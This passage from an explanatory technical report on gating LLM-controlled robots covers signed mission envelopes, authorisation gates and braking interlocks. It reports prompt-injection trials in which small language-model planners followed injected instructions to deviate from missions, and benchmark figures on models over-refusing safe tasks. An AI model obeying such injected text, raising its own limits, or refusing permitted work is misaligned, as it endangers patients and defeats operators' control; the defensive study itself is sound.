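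The stage conditions need more structure than a list of numbers. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) divides such conditions into invariants, guards and abort conditions. An invariant, such as the speed limit, must hold throughout the task. A guard must hold before a particular action. For example, the robot must be standing still in the handover bay before the lid opens. An abort condition, such as the lid sensor reporting an open lid in the corridor, stops the task at once. In the paper's system, SafeGate, the robot then rejects all further actions in that task.

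VDA 5050, an interface between mobile robots and the software that directs a fleet, already provides a shared industry format for some of these fields. VDA (2026), the German automotive industry association, developed it with the engineering association VDMA. Version 3.0 introduced zones for robots that choose their own paths, and VDA gives restricted areas and one-way routes as examples. BlueBotics adds in its vendor's guide, *VDA 5050 Explained*, that a zone can impose a speed limit, but warns that some robots support only certain types of zone or none. It describes zones as a tool for traffic management. A hospital that wanted to use them as safety limits would still need something independent of the planner to enforce them.

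### What the numbers depend on

The corner (30, 2.4) has no meaning without a map. If a technician rebuilds the map and the new origin is four metres further along the corridor, the rectangle that covered the bay of room 14 will cover a different stretch of wall. A shift the other way could put it over the bay of room 12. The signature would still be valid, since nobody changed the numbers. The envelope therefore has to name the map version and the coordinate frame, meaning the origin and the directions of the axes, and the checker has to refuse to work with any other. As a similar safeguard, VDA 5050 position messages include the map's identity and a flag for whether the position is trustworthy.

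Confusing units causes the same kind of error. If a limit of 5 degrees per second is read as 5 radians per second, it becomes about 57 times as high.

The envelope should specify the payload because it affects what the robot can safely do at a given speed. With the same braking force, adding 20 kg to a 60 kg robot would lengthen its braking distance by a third. A full tray of open cups might also need gentler acceleration than a sealed box of the same weight. VDA 5050 lets a robot declare separate acceleration and deceleration limits for each type of load.

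### A surgical robot whose limits change by phase

A partial nephrectomy removes a kidney tumour and a layer of tissue around it, and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, built a robot that cuts autonomously under human supervision. One arm carries a depth camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum gripper. Before each cut, a neural network infers the hidden shape of the tumour and kidney from the visible surface, and a planner computes a path intended to remove 6 mm of surrounding tissue with the tumour.

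The motion software limits the speed according to the phase of the operation. The last column shows how long the needle would take to cross the 6 mm margin at full speed.

| Phase | Speed | Rotation | Time to cross 6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting or moving in tissue | 2 mm/s | 5°/s | 3 s |
| Near tissue, without contact | 5 mm/s | 5°/s | 1.2 s |
| Free space | 60 mm/s | 15°/s | 0.1 s |

Kilmer and colleagues chose a cutting speed that gives the supervisor about three seconds to react before a wrong cut reaches the tumour. A single speed limit for the whole operation would be either much too fast for cutting or thirty times slower than necessary for returning the arm to its starting position.

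The system has other interlocks. An assistant can make the arms hold still and reject all outside commands, and can also unplug the cutting needle. The supervisor can shut down the motion program, which triggers a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds on one arm and 8 on the other. The supervisor also sees every planned cut on a screen and must approve it before the arm moves. Kilmer and colleagues call this approval the principal protection against unintended cutting.

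The tests used hydrogel kidneys modelled on scans from four patients. In eight operations, the robot made 77 cuts and removed every tumour without cutting into it. Hydrogel kidneys don't bleed, though, and eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, about one plan in five, usually because the network's picture of the kidney didn't match what the supervisor saw. The experiments therefore show that human approval caught errors, but they didn't test the speed limits separately.

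A phase-dependent limit also requires a trustworthy signal of the current phase. If a learned controller could report that the needle was in free space, it could raise its own speed limit. In the surgical system, a conventional state machine controls the order of the phases. On the delivery robot, the box reader, lid switch and wheel sensors could show which stage the mission has reached without relying on the model.

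### Harm inside the envelope

For comparison, Kilmer and colleagues also ran a version that inferred the anatomy only once, before the first cut. It then assumed that the tumour kept its shape and moved rigidly with the gripper, but the tissue stretched. The robot cut into the tumour in three of the four operations, and the supervisor halted the fourth when the tools came too close together. The rest of the procedure was the same, so slow cutting and a human supervisor did not prevent the damage. A speed limit contains no information about where the tumour is, and by the later cuts the surrounding tissue hides the tumour from view.

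A sequence of permitted steps can also cause harm. The delivery robot is allowed to drive along the corridor and to wait. If it waits in front of a fire door, it blocks an escape route without breaking any limit in the table. The hospital can add a rule about fire doors once someone has identified the hazard.

Obi and colleagues tested this problem in 30 simulated household scenarios, all hazardous. In ten, the danger came from a combination of harmless elements. In another ten, the command left out something important, such as what was in a bottle. In the rest, the robot could carry out the action safely but left a hazard behind. RoboGuard, which had blocked nearly all unsafe plans in its developers' own tests, authorised 28 of the 30. SafeGate blocked all 30, but its own developers designed the test, and a system that refused everything would have done equally well. RoboGuard's result is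 still a warning that rules written in advance can do well on the hazards they mention and miss most of the others.

Some hazards depend on properties that the checker doesn't represent. A checker that represents only shapes and distances treats a cup of water and a dry sponge alike when a robot carries them over a laptop. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* by having people remotely steer a robot arm as it carried various objects around a table. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and some books without a filter, it violated at least one limit in 59% of time steps. A filter for collisions and joint limits reduced this to 42%, and one that also had rules about liquids and electronics reduced it to zero.

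To add such a rule, the system queries a language model for positions that are unsafe for the carried object, and the model returns a pair such as "laptop, above". The software fits a smooth shape to the camera's measurements of the laptop and extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach. The filter receives the rule as ordinary geometry, like the polygons on the hospital map, and keeps the gripper out of that shape. It can also slow the arm near sensitive objects and keep the cup upright. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) proposes the same approach for robots with two arms. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University plans to write the rules in a human-readable form, such as *avoid(above(glass, laptop))*.

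Brunke and colleagues' count of zero violations covers only the rules that the system had generated. If the language model had failed to list a hazard, the count would not have included violations related to it. Each term added to the envelope also requires a way to detect what it describes. If the patient in room 14 moved to room 9 at noon, the robot would still deliver the box to room 14 as approved, because the envelope has no field for the patient. Adding that field would help only if the robot could also read a wristband or query the hospital's bed list.

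### Too loose or too tight

The easiest envelope to write covers the whole floor all day at 1.2 m/s. The robot would rarely get stuck, but an intruder could send the medicines to any room. The envelope in the table allows only one destination, but a bed parked across the corridor would end the delivery. The hospital could approve a second corridor in advance, which would give the robot a way round the bed without adding a destination. Chepuri and Srivastava allow such alternatives if they are part of the signed mission and the planner can't add them later.

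Obi and colleagues' main experiment gives an idea of the trade-off, although it tested whether a system would authorise or block whole tasks and didn't vary the width of an envelope. They used 230 synthetic household and service tasks, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous.

| System | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP, which checks plans against formal rules | 85.5% | 26% |
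| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 12.0% | 0% |

Gemini authorised no unsafe tasks, but it refused or queried seven out of eight safe ones, which would make a robot of little use. SafeGate, which links each hazard to a human-written template for preventing it, also authorised no unsafe tasks but accepted more than 90% of safe ones. The right response to an ambiguous task is to ask, but SafeGate asked about only 28% of ambiguous tasks, while GPT-4o asked about 91%.

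### Who writes and approves the limits

The pharmacist knows which medicine should go to which room, but probably not how far the robot rolls after braking. The manufacturer knows the brakes but has never seen the building, so it makes sense to divide the work in the same way as the limits. The manufacturer sets the machine limits, the hospital's technical and safety staff draw the regions and set the site rules, and the pharmacist selects a robot, a box, a destination and a time. Most deliveries would use regions that someone had already reviewed, so the pharmacist would have only a few values to check.

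Riskier missions can require more approvals. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest one operator for driving along a public corridor, an operator and a supervisor for entering a restricted area, and a larger group for handling hazardous material. The system has to determine the risk from the action itself, because otherwise a planner could avoid the second approval by describing a restricted area as an ordinary room.

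Writing all this by hand is slow, so developers want language models to help. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) surveys projects that convert safety texts into formal rules, and reports that one of these methods greatly reduced the cost of expert modelling. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), GPT-4o turned spoken-style safety instructions into correct constraints in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, which is the right response to an unclear order.

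The results are much worse for more complex rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) collects results for PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem through its actions and goals. More than 96% of the models' translations followed the grammar, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. A program that checks only a draft's grammar would therefore accept many drafts that permit the wrong thing. The survey also points out that checking the meaning automatically requires a correct formal description to compare the draft with, and for a new task the draft may be the only description available.

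A model can miss necessary constraints or add unnecessary ones. When Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's constraints with a list of more than 50 correct ones, its best version found 99% of them, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. A robot with those constraints would be safe but often stuck. They had adjusted the prompt until the results were good enough, so performance on new scenes may be lower. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but these would still be a problem if nobody could tell which drafts contained them.

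### Does human confirmation solve the problem?

In Chepuri and Srivastava's approach, the model may only propose the fields. A fixed program checks their format, and the operator confirms the structured version before the system signs it. If an order is ambiguous, such as "bring the package to the office" in a building with several offices, the operator has to clarify it first. The display highlights permissions that affect privacy or physical safety.

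This should work well when the wrong value is in plain sight. A pharmacist who ordered a delivery to room 14 has a good chance of noticing "room 12" on the screen. The surgical supervisor asked for new plans 20 times, which is evidence that an expert can catch errors when the plan appears as a picture and covers only the next cut. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also reports that, for rules in linear temporal logic (a notation for the order of events), questions and corrections raised translation accuracy from 44% to 86%, which still leaves about one rule in seven wrong.

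Omissions are harder to notice. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted reading showed a low battery. The mission policy didn't include that condition, so the gate accepted a return it should have refused. When Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. An operator reviewing the original policy would have seen that the robot was allowed to return to base, which looks reasonable. The researchers didn't test whether operators notice such gaps.

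The reviewer's knowledge matters too. For *T3 Planner* (2025), people familiar with formal methods checked the language model's translations. A pharmacist can't be expected to do that, or to recognise from the numbers (30, 2.4) that a rectangle covers the right bay. Repetition probably makes the review less reliable, since someone who confirms fifty correct deliveries a day may stop reading the details.

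The hospital can make the confirmation easier by showing the regions on a floor plan and marking what differs from the last approved delivery. It can also test the draft against a list of actions that the checker must refuse, such as opening the lid in the corridor or returning to base with a full battery. The safety staff would write this list once, without seeing the model's draft, so that the list is less likely to share the draft's omissions. If the model can only choose among regions and conditions that people have reviewed, it can still pick the wrong room, but it can't draw a new polygon or drop the rule about the lid.

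## How does the robot know that the envelope is genuine and still valid?

The delivery robot receives its mission envelope over the hospital's wireless network, where an intruder might send messages too. Before the robot moves, its checker must confirm that an authorised person approved the exact regions, speeds and times in the envelope, and that the approval is still valid.

### From checksum to signature

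A checksum is a short number, computed from a message, that lets the receiver detect accidental damage. The simplest kind adds up the bytes of the message. If interference changes a speed limit from 1.0 to 1.8 m/s, the sum the robot computes differs from the one it received, and the robot discards the message. But an intruder who changes room 14 to room 12 can also compute a matching checksum, because the calculation involves no secret.

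A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys, a private key that only the signer has and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The public key does not help anyone produce a new signature.

RSA, one of the oldest methods, shows how this is possible. Take a public key made up of *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and a private key *d* = 7. Suppose the message has been boiled down to the number 4. The signer computes

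*4⁷ mod 33 = 16*

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33, and sends 16 as the signature. The robot computes

*16³ mod 33 = 4*

and compares the result with the number it gets from the message. If an intruder has altered the message so that it now yields 5, the two numbers differ and the robot refuses it. To sign the altered message, the intruder would need *d*, and calculating *d* requires the prime factors of *n*. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the 617-digit numbers in common use. Real systems also pad the number in a prescribed way before signing it.

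An envelope is too long for the signature calculation, so the signer first applies a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody has yet found two messages with the same SHA-256 hash. A signature on the hash therefore protects every field of the envelope.

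### One envelope, from the pharmacy to the robot

At 13:50, the pharmacist confirms the delivery of box M-318 to room 14. The hospital's software then turns the confirmed fields into a string of bytes, and there must be only one way to do this. If the pharmacy's software writes the speed limit as "1.0" and the robot's software writes it as "1.00", the hashes differ and the robot rejects a genuine envelope. It would be worse if two different envelopes produced the same bytes. If the software joined the room and floor numbers without a separator, room 14 on floor 2 and room 1 on floor 42 would both become "142", and a signature for one would be valid for the other.

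Chepuri and Srivastava therefore sign a canonical encoding, which gives every mission exactly one byte string. In their design, AuthGuard-R, the signature σ on a mission *M* is

*σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))*

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The tag is a fixed label for mission envelopes. Without it, an intruder might be able to pass off a signature from another part of the system, such as a log entry, as a signature on a mission.

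The software sends the robot the envelope, the signature and the signer's certificate. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority such as the hospital's IT department, that a public key belongs to a particular person or role. Even on an untrusted network, an intruder can block or delay the envelope but can't alter it unnoticed. If the contents are confidential, the hospital also has to encrypt them, because a signature doesn't hide them.

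The robot then runs a series of checks, and one failure is enough for it to refuse the envelope.

| The robot confirms that | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| an authority it trusts issued the signer's certificate, which is still valid | an intruder could sign with a key of their own |
| the signature matches the envelope | someone could change the room or the speed limit after the approval |
| the envelope uses a format version it supports | it could misread a field whose meaning has changed |
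| the time is between 14:00 and 14:30 | it could act on an approval from last week |
| the single-use number is new | an intruder could resend the envelope to trigger a second trip |
| it has received no newer version of the mission | it could follow an order that the pharmacist has since corrected |
| the envelope names unit 7 | a heavier robot with weaker brakes could carry out the mission |

The certificate should also limit what its holder may approve, so that a pharmacist's key can't authorise a change to the site limits. For the last check, the robot needs a trustworthy record of its own identity. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against relying on a name supplied by the network, since an attacker could rewrite it, and suggest tying the identity to a device certificate or a security chip.

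### Verifying once and comparing often

Checking a signature takes far more computation than a comparison such as *|v| ≤ 1.0*, which takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. Assume the robot's small safety processor needs 10 milliseconds to verify a signature, which is a realistic order of magnitude for a microcontroller. If the processor checks 50 commands a second, it has 20 milliseconds for each, and verifying the signature every time would use half of that. In a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second, each cycle lasts only 1 millisecond, so the verification wouldn't fit.

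Repeating the verification would also tell the robot nothing new, as long as the envelope in its memory stays the same. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest verifying the signature when the mission starts or changes and keeping the verified envelope in protected memory. For a mission with ℓ actions, the average cost of checking an action is then

*(C(signature) + C(hash)) / ℓ + C(comparisons) + C(log)*

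On a two-minute drive with 50 commands a second, ℓ is 6,000, so the assumed 10 milliseconds add less than 2 microseconds to each check. The paper gives no measured times, but it points out that the slowest checks matter more than the average, because a check that is usually fast but occasionally stalls can still disturb the robot's motion.

The saving creates a weak point, because if a faulty or hostile program changes the stored limit from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s after the verification, every later comparison will use the wrong number. The verified copy therefore needs to be in memory that the learned controller's software can't write to, such as a separate partition or the safety controller's own memory. The robot could also verify the stored copy again every ten seconds, which would take 0.1% of the processor's time under the same assumption.

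The robot has to repeat some checks during the mission because their results can change. The envelope may expire, the pharmacist may revoke the approval, and the permission to open the lid lapses once the robot has handed over the box.

### Stolen keys, wrong clocks and restored memory

The robot stores only public keys for checking envelopes, so a thief who takes it apart can't use those keys to sign new envelopes. An intruder who can write to the robot's memory is more dangerous, because they can replace the hospital authority's public key with their own and then issue certificates that this robot will accept.

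The private keys are the more attractive target. If the pharmacist's key is an ordinary file on the pharmacy computer, malicious software can copy it and sign envelopes from anywhere. A smart card that signs internally prevents this, but malicious software on the computer can still display room 14 while sending the card an order for room 12. The safest arrangement therefore shows the pharmacist the order on a separate device before the card signs it. A central server that signs for every pharmacist is easier to manage, but anyone who takes it over can approve any delivery. If a key is stolen, the hospital has to revoke its certificate, and the revocation has no effect on a robot until the robot receives it.

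An expiry time is only as reliable as the robot's clock. If someone sets the clock back by a day at 14:10, yesterday's envelope for 14:00 to 14:30 is inside its time window again. A frozen clock, which hid old sensor readings from the safety board in the drone simulation, would also stop an envelope from expiring. To defend against this, the robot can store the latest time it has seen and refuse any earlier time. It can also use a separate timer that starts when it loads the envelope and ends a thirty-minute permission after thirty minutes, whatever the clock shows.

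The single-use number, or nonce, works only if the robot stores the numbers it has already used. Chepuri and Srivastava use a registry that lists each mission as issued, active, completed, revoked or expired. If someone restores an old copy of that registry, a completed mission becomes active again, even though its signature is genuine and the pharmacy never reused its number. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a technician restores a backup after a crash. The paper suggests storage that survives crashes, a record kept on a trusted remote computer, or a monotonic counter, which can only increase.

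A monotonic counter is a hardware counter that software can raise but never lower. If the hospital numbers each robot's envelopes in order and the robot stores the last number in such a counter, it can refuse that number and every lower one, even after someone has restored the rest of its memory to an earlier state. The robot then has to load its envelopes in order. If it loads envelope 52 before envelope 51, the hospital has to issue 51 again under a new number.

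### Message security in ROS 2 and MAVLink

The envelope's signature protects the approval, but not the thousands of messages that the robot's programs exchange during a mission. By default, ROS 2 lets any program that can reach the robot's network send messages on its channels. A set of tools called SROS2 can give each program a certificate, encrypt the traffic and restrict each program to certain channels. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend it as a layer beneath their own gate. SROS2 can't replace the gate, because a learned controller with a valid certificate can still send an authentic command to drive to room 12.

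MAVLink, a message format widely used in drones, includes a checksum in every message and, since version 2, an optional signature. The sender hashes the message together with a secret key and a timestamp and attaches the first 48 bits of the result. The receiver prevents replay by refusing any message whose timestamp is no later than that of the last one on the same link. But both ends hold the same secret key, so anyone who extracts it from a captured drone can also forge messages that appear to come from the ground station. RSA signatures would avoid this because the drone would hold only the public key.

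Neither mechanism detects changes made to the robot's own software after the approval. Such changes can matter because a signed speed limit, for example, may assume certain brake settings. A post on a forum for ROS developers, *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, presents a tool called RLSOK that compares the current configuration with an approved one. When its developer swapped the program controlling five joints, the result changed from "would allow" to "would block". This is weak evidence for the tool because the joints were simulated and the tool sent no commands. Another forum member replied that they couldn't work out what it did. The idea is reasonable, and a hospital could apply it by listing the approved software versions in the envelope.

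### AuthGuard-R

AuthGuard-R combines most of these checks in a gate between a language-model planner and the robot. The operator's signed mission, which the paper calls a mission token, includes the robot's identity, the mission's limits, an expiry time, a nonce, a version number and the rules for further approvals. The planner can propose any action, but changing the token requires a new signature.

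Planners produce proposals in different formats, such as program code or free text, so another program first converts each proposal into a standard format. This program must not guess, for example by substituting the nearest box when a proposal names one that doesn't exist. It also labels each value with its origin, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the model itself. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may set the destination.

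These labels matter because anyone who can put text or speech in front of the robot can try to change its plan. If someone posts a notice in the corridor that room 12 is taking room 14's deliveries, the planner may well propose room 12. The gate will reject the proposal because it doesn't match the signed destination. If the notice is true, the pharmacist can sign a new version of the mission, and the robot will mark the old one as superseded.

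A second gate checks whether the action is physically safe. With *G(A)* for the authorisation gate and *G(S)* for the safety gate, each giving 1 for yes and 0 for no, the robot executes an action only if

*G(A) = 1 and G(S) = 1*

Chepuri and Srivastava put the authorisation gate first, which avoids running a safety calculation for an action that nobody approved. The order doesn't affect which actions get through.

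The system calculates a risk score from the action, the place, the force and similar factors, and this score determines how many approvals the action needs. The riskiest actions require *t* approvals from a group of *n* people. A threshold signature can enforce this by dividing a key into *n* shares, any *t* of which can sign together. Each approval applies to one action in one version of the mission and soon expires, so approval to enter one storeroom doesn't let the robot into the others. The computation takes little time compared with reaching the supervisor.

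The gate records every decision in a hash-chained log. Entry *i* has the hash

*L(i) = H(L(i−1) ‖ record i)*

so changing an old record changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the entire chain, and the system therefore signs the latest hash from time to time or stores a copy elsewhere. If it does this once an hour, an intruder could still delete up to an hour of records without immediate detection. The log also can't reveal an event that the gate never recorded.

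AuthGuard-R also blocks an action when sensor data is stale or the gate's software fails. This could leave a robot unable to do anything useful in an emergency, so the design includes a small set of actions approved in advance, each allowed only under narrow conditions. The examples in the paper are stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Returning to a safe position is the riskiest, because the robot has to determine its location and drive there. Chepuri and Srivastava also require that a crashed gate never cause the robot to execute the planner's raw commands.

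### What AuthGuard-R's proofs and tests establish

The main proof concerns an attacker who controls the planner and everything it reads, and who has already seen many genuine signed missions. It shows that

*P(gate accepts an unauthorised action) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)*

where a hash collision means two different missions with the same hash. Both probabilities are negligible for any attacker with realistic computing power. The strength of this result is that it makes no assumption about the planner's good behaviour, so it holds for a model that an attacker has completely taken over.

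The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't have the signing key and can't alter the gate, the clock, the registry or the position estimate, or send commands directly to the motors. It also assumes that the program that standardises the planner's proposals represents them correctly. Some of the other proofs do little more than restate such assumptions. The one on replay, for example, assumes that the registry keeps a correct record of every completed mission and concludes that no completed mission can run again. Engineers can still use the assumptions as a list of the parts they have to protect. The position estimate is probably the hardest to protect, since Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the gate could approve an action in the wrong room if the estimate were wrong.

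They built a prototype in about 1,800 lines of Python, using the Ed25519 signature method, and tested it on eleven unauthorised actions that they had designed to be physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven. The two gates together refused all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions.

They then ran 240 trials in which a language model planned a mission while reading an injected instruction to deviate from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction in 23 of 120 trials, accepting the wrong object in 17 of them, and Qwen2.5 7B followed it in 86 of 120. The gate refused all 109 resulting actions. Both are small models, and the strongest current ones might follow such instructions less often, but a hospital would still need something to catch the remaining cases.

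The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted a trial as a deviation only if the planner's action changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate compares those same fields. A program without bugs should therefore refuse every deviation. The trials are a useful test for bugs, but they give little information about how often the gate would refuse legitimate work, for which there were only seven test cases. No robot or simulator carried out the actions, so the tests also didn't cover the path from the gate to the motors.

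### India's "No Permission, No Take-off"

India applied the idea to drones nationwide. Under its "No Permission, No Take-off" (NPNT) scheme, a drone must hold a signed permission file before it can start a flight. The Quality Council of India's user guide, *NPNT Test Tool*, describes the file and how to test whether a drone complies.

The file identifies the drone and its operator and sets a start time, an end time, a maximum altitude, the corners of the permitted area and a limit on the number of take-offs. The sample file allows ten take-offs and a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The file has an RSA signature on a SHA-256 hash and specifies the canonical encoding, so it closely resembles the envelope for the delivery robot. It comes with its own certificate, which a drone has to check against a key it already trusts. Otherwise, anyone could sign a file and enclose a matching certificate.

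In the first set of tests, the drone stays on the ground. The tester loads six files in turn, and the drone should start for only one. The other five have faults such as an invalid signature, the wrong drone, the wrong operator, or a time or place that doesn't match, and the drone has to report the correct fault. None of the listed cases reuses a permission after its last allowed take-off, so a drone could pass these tests without any protection against replay.

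In the flight tests, the tester makes two normal flights, one that leaves the permitted area and one that continues past its end time. To pass, the drone has to record each violation at least once a second. One sample log contains 15 entries from outside the permitted area, one for each second. A drone that refused to cross the boundary would have no such entries and would fail. NPNT, as these tests define it, therefore blocks unauthorised take-offs but only records what happens after take-off.

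The drone signs each log with its own key and includes a value from the previous log, so that an inspector can detect a missing flight. The guide describes this value inconsistently. Its format table calls the value a SHA-256 hash of the log's content, but the second and third sample logs contain the signature of the previous log. Two manufacturers could each follow the guide and produce logs that don't match, which a single encoding is supposed to prevent.

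Where the check runs also matters. Sundararaj and Venugopalan (2024), in *Dynamic Pre-Boot Configuration for Flight Systems*, a patent application from the avionics company Arinc, argue that NPNT software running as an ordinary application is open to tampering. They propose moving the check into the firmware, which would download and validate the permission file before starting the operating system. This would make it harder to take off with a forged file. But the firmware passes the limits through the operating system to the application that flies the drone, so an intruder who takes over that application during the flight could still ignore them.

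India's rules of March 2021 made NPNT a legal requirement for all but the smallest drones, according to Mondaq's *The Unmanned Aircraft System Rules 2021 Key Highlights and Summary*. Companies and researchers considered the rules too restrictive, partly because of the paperwork and permissions they required, and the government replaced them in August. DeshGujarat's *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021* (2021) reports that the new rules left NPNT, tracking beacons and geofencing for later notification, with six months for the industry to comply. The new rules also abolished permissions in "green zones", according to India's Press Information Bureau, so drones flying there have no permission file to check.

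Not everyone welcomed the retreat from mandatory features. iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, had argued in its response to the draft rules that NPNT and altitude limits would greatly improve safety and security. But *Cleared for take-off* (Alawadhi and Majumder, 2021) reports that senior officials feared restrictions would stifle a promising industry. The objections that prevailed were about the burden on operators, not whether the signatures worked.

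NPNT has probably remained optional since then. In September 2025, India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) published a draft drone law that again leaves the mandatory safety features to be specified in a later notification. In July 2026, a minister told parliament that the 2021 rules, with later amendments, had liberalised drone operations, and that flights in green zones needed no prior permission. The Tribune's *Centre counts drone reforms, says 49,000 remote pilots trained till July 15* (2026) reports the reply and mentions no NPNT requirement. However, some summaries, such as Mondaq's *Drone Regulatory Developments in India Insights for Decision Makers*, list NPNT as mandatory under the current rules, which conflicts with the government's 2021 account.

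### Genuine but out of date

A signature doesn't guarantee that an envelope's instructions are sensible. If the pharmacist picks the wrong patient and signs, every check in the table still succeeds. An envelope that is right at 13:50 can also be wrong by 14:10. McPhillips (2026), in *AgentEnvelope*, gives the example of a robot with a signed instruction to collect a trolley from a bay. If someone moves the trolley, the instruction is wrong but the signature is still valid.

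The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no status as a standard. It adds a second record to the signed instruction, listing the facts the approval depends on. In the worked example, the record lists trolley 4 at bay 7 and expires after five minutes. After 81 seconds, a warehouse system reports the trolley at bay 4, and two seconds later the evaluator denies the action. McPhillips also recommends that the evidence for renewing a robot's permission come from sources sufficiently independent of that robot, because a robot that is wrong about the warehouse would otherwise confirm its own mistake.

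The hospital could similarly have the ward's computer confirm, just before the robot sets off, that room 14 still expects box M-318. This check would catch an order that a doctor had cancelled at 14:05, but not an error in the robot's position estimate, because the ward can confirm only the order.

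## How does the interlock check a command, and what replaces one it refuses?

At 14:12, the delivery robot is in the corridor with a valid envelope, and its learned controller commands a speed of 1.0 m/s. The gate on the robot's computer has 20 milliseconds to pass this command to the motors or replace it. The envelope permits that speed in the corridor but doesn't cover whether the robot still has room to stop, so the gate has to work that out from fresh measurements.

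### Checks on the command itself

The simplest checks need almost no information about the surroundings. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide for developers who move trained controllers onto real robots, recommends placing a series of them between the model and the motor driver. The limits below are illustrative values for the delivery robot.

| Check | Limit | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Valid number | a finite number in the expected format | an undefined result, such as 0/0 |
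| Range | −1.0 to 1.0 m/s | 10 m/s after a unit error |
| Change per step | speed up by at most 0.02 m/s per command | a jump from standstill to full speed |
| Age | the image behind the command is at most 0.5 s old | a command from a server that has stalled |

Whether a check works can depend on small details in how it is written. Computers represent an undefined result as "not a number", and every ordering comparison with that value is false. If *v* is not a number, a program that refuses a command if *v > 1.0* lets the command through, while a program that accepts a command only if *|v| ≤ 1.0* refuses it.

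The order of the limits also matters. The guide applies the rate-of-change limit after the range limit. Suppose a developer reverses them and the model commands 10 m/s for three seconds. The rate limiter's output climbs to 3 m/s, while the range check holds the wheels at 1.0 m/s. If the model then commands a stop, the rate limiter's output takes two seconds to fall to 1.0 m/s, and the robot drives two metres before it begins to slow. The rate limit should also not apply to emergency braking.

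The age check should measure a command's age from when the camera took the image. A server stuck on an old image can still send new messages, and Gao and colleagues point out that a target can become outdated while the robot is still sensing and computing. If commands stop arriving, the guide allows the controller to hold the last safe target or enter a safe state. Holding the last target keeps an arm that receives positions still, but a robot that receives speeds will keep driving.

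Developers can test this layer without the model. The guide suggests feeding it an invalid number and an out-of-range target, then cutting off the commands mid-run.

### Room to stop

Suppose the corridor region ends at a fire door, and the robot is 0.3 m from it at 1.0 m/s. Another command of 1.0 m/s passes all four checks. With a reaction delay τ of 0.1 s and a braking deceleration *a* of 1.0 m/s², however, the robot needs

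*vτ + v²/(2a) = 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0²/(2 × 1.0) = 0.6 m*

to stop. Even if it starts to react immediately, it reaches the boundary at about 0.77 m/s and would come to rest 0.3 m beyond it.

The speed limit therefore has to fall as the robot approaches the boundary. If *d* is the distance from the robot's front edge to the boundary, the robot can stop in time only if

*0.1v + v²/2 ≤ d*

Solving this for the speed gives

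*v ≤ −0.1 + √(0.01 + 2d)*

The position estimate may be wrong by 0.1 m, as assumed for the mission envelope, so the gate should subtract 0.1 m from *d* first.

| Distance to the boundary | Allowed speed | Allowed speed with the 0.1 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.68 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The margin slows the robot only a little in the open corridor but a lot near the door. A robot docking in a narrow bay needs either a better position estimate or plenty of time.

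The gate has to apply the formula to the measured speed as well as the commanded one. If the robot is already moving at 1.0 m/s when it is 0.3 m from the door, a command to slow to 0.68 m/s satisfies the inequality but comes too late. This shouldn't happen if the gate applies the limit from the start, because following the curve in the table requires at most 0.91 m/s² of deceleration, which the brakes can provide.

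The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. The delay must cover all the time from the sensor reading until the brakes take hold, including the wait for the next check. A heavier load or a wet floor lengthens the braking distance. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 1.1 m to stop instead of 0.6 m.

The formula also assumes that the boundary does not move. A person walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s covers 1.3 m in the 1.1 s the robot takes to stop, so the robot would have to start reacting at a distance of about 1.9 m, more than three times the distance for a door.

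### Control barrier functions

The braking formula works well for one boundary straight ahead. A robot moving at an angle to a wall, or an arm moving among several objects, needs a more general method that can change a command's direction as well as its size. Control barrier functions are a common choice.

The designer defines a function *h(x)* of the robot's state *x*. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The simplest choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter then requires

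*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The more distance the robot has left, the faster it may use it up. At *h* = 0, the right-hand side is zero and the robot may not get any closer.

If the model's command *u(model)* violates this condition, the filter calculates the closest command that satisfies it:

*u(safe) = the u that minimises ‖u − u(model)‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh*

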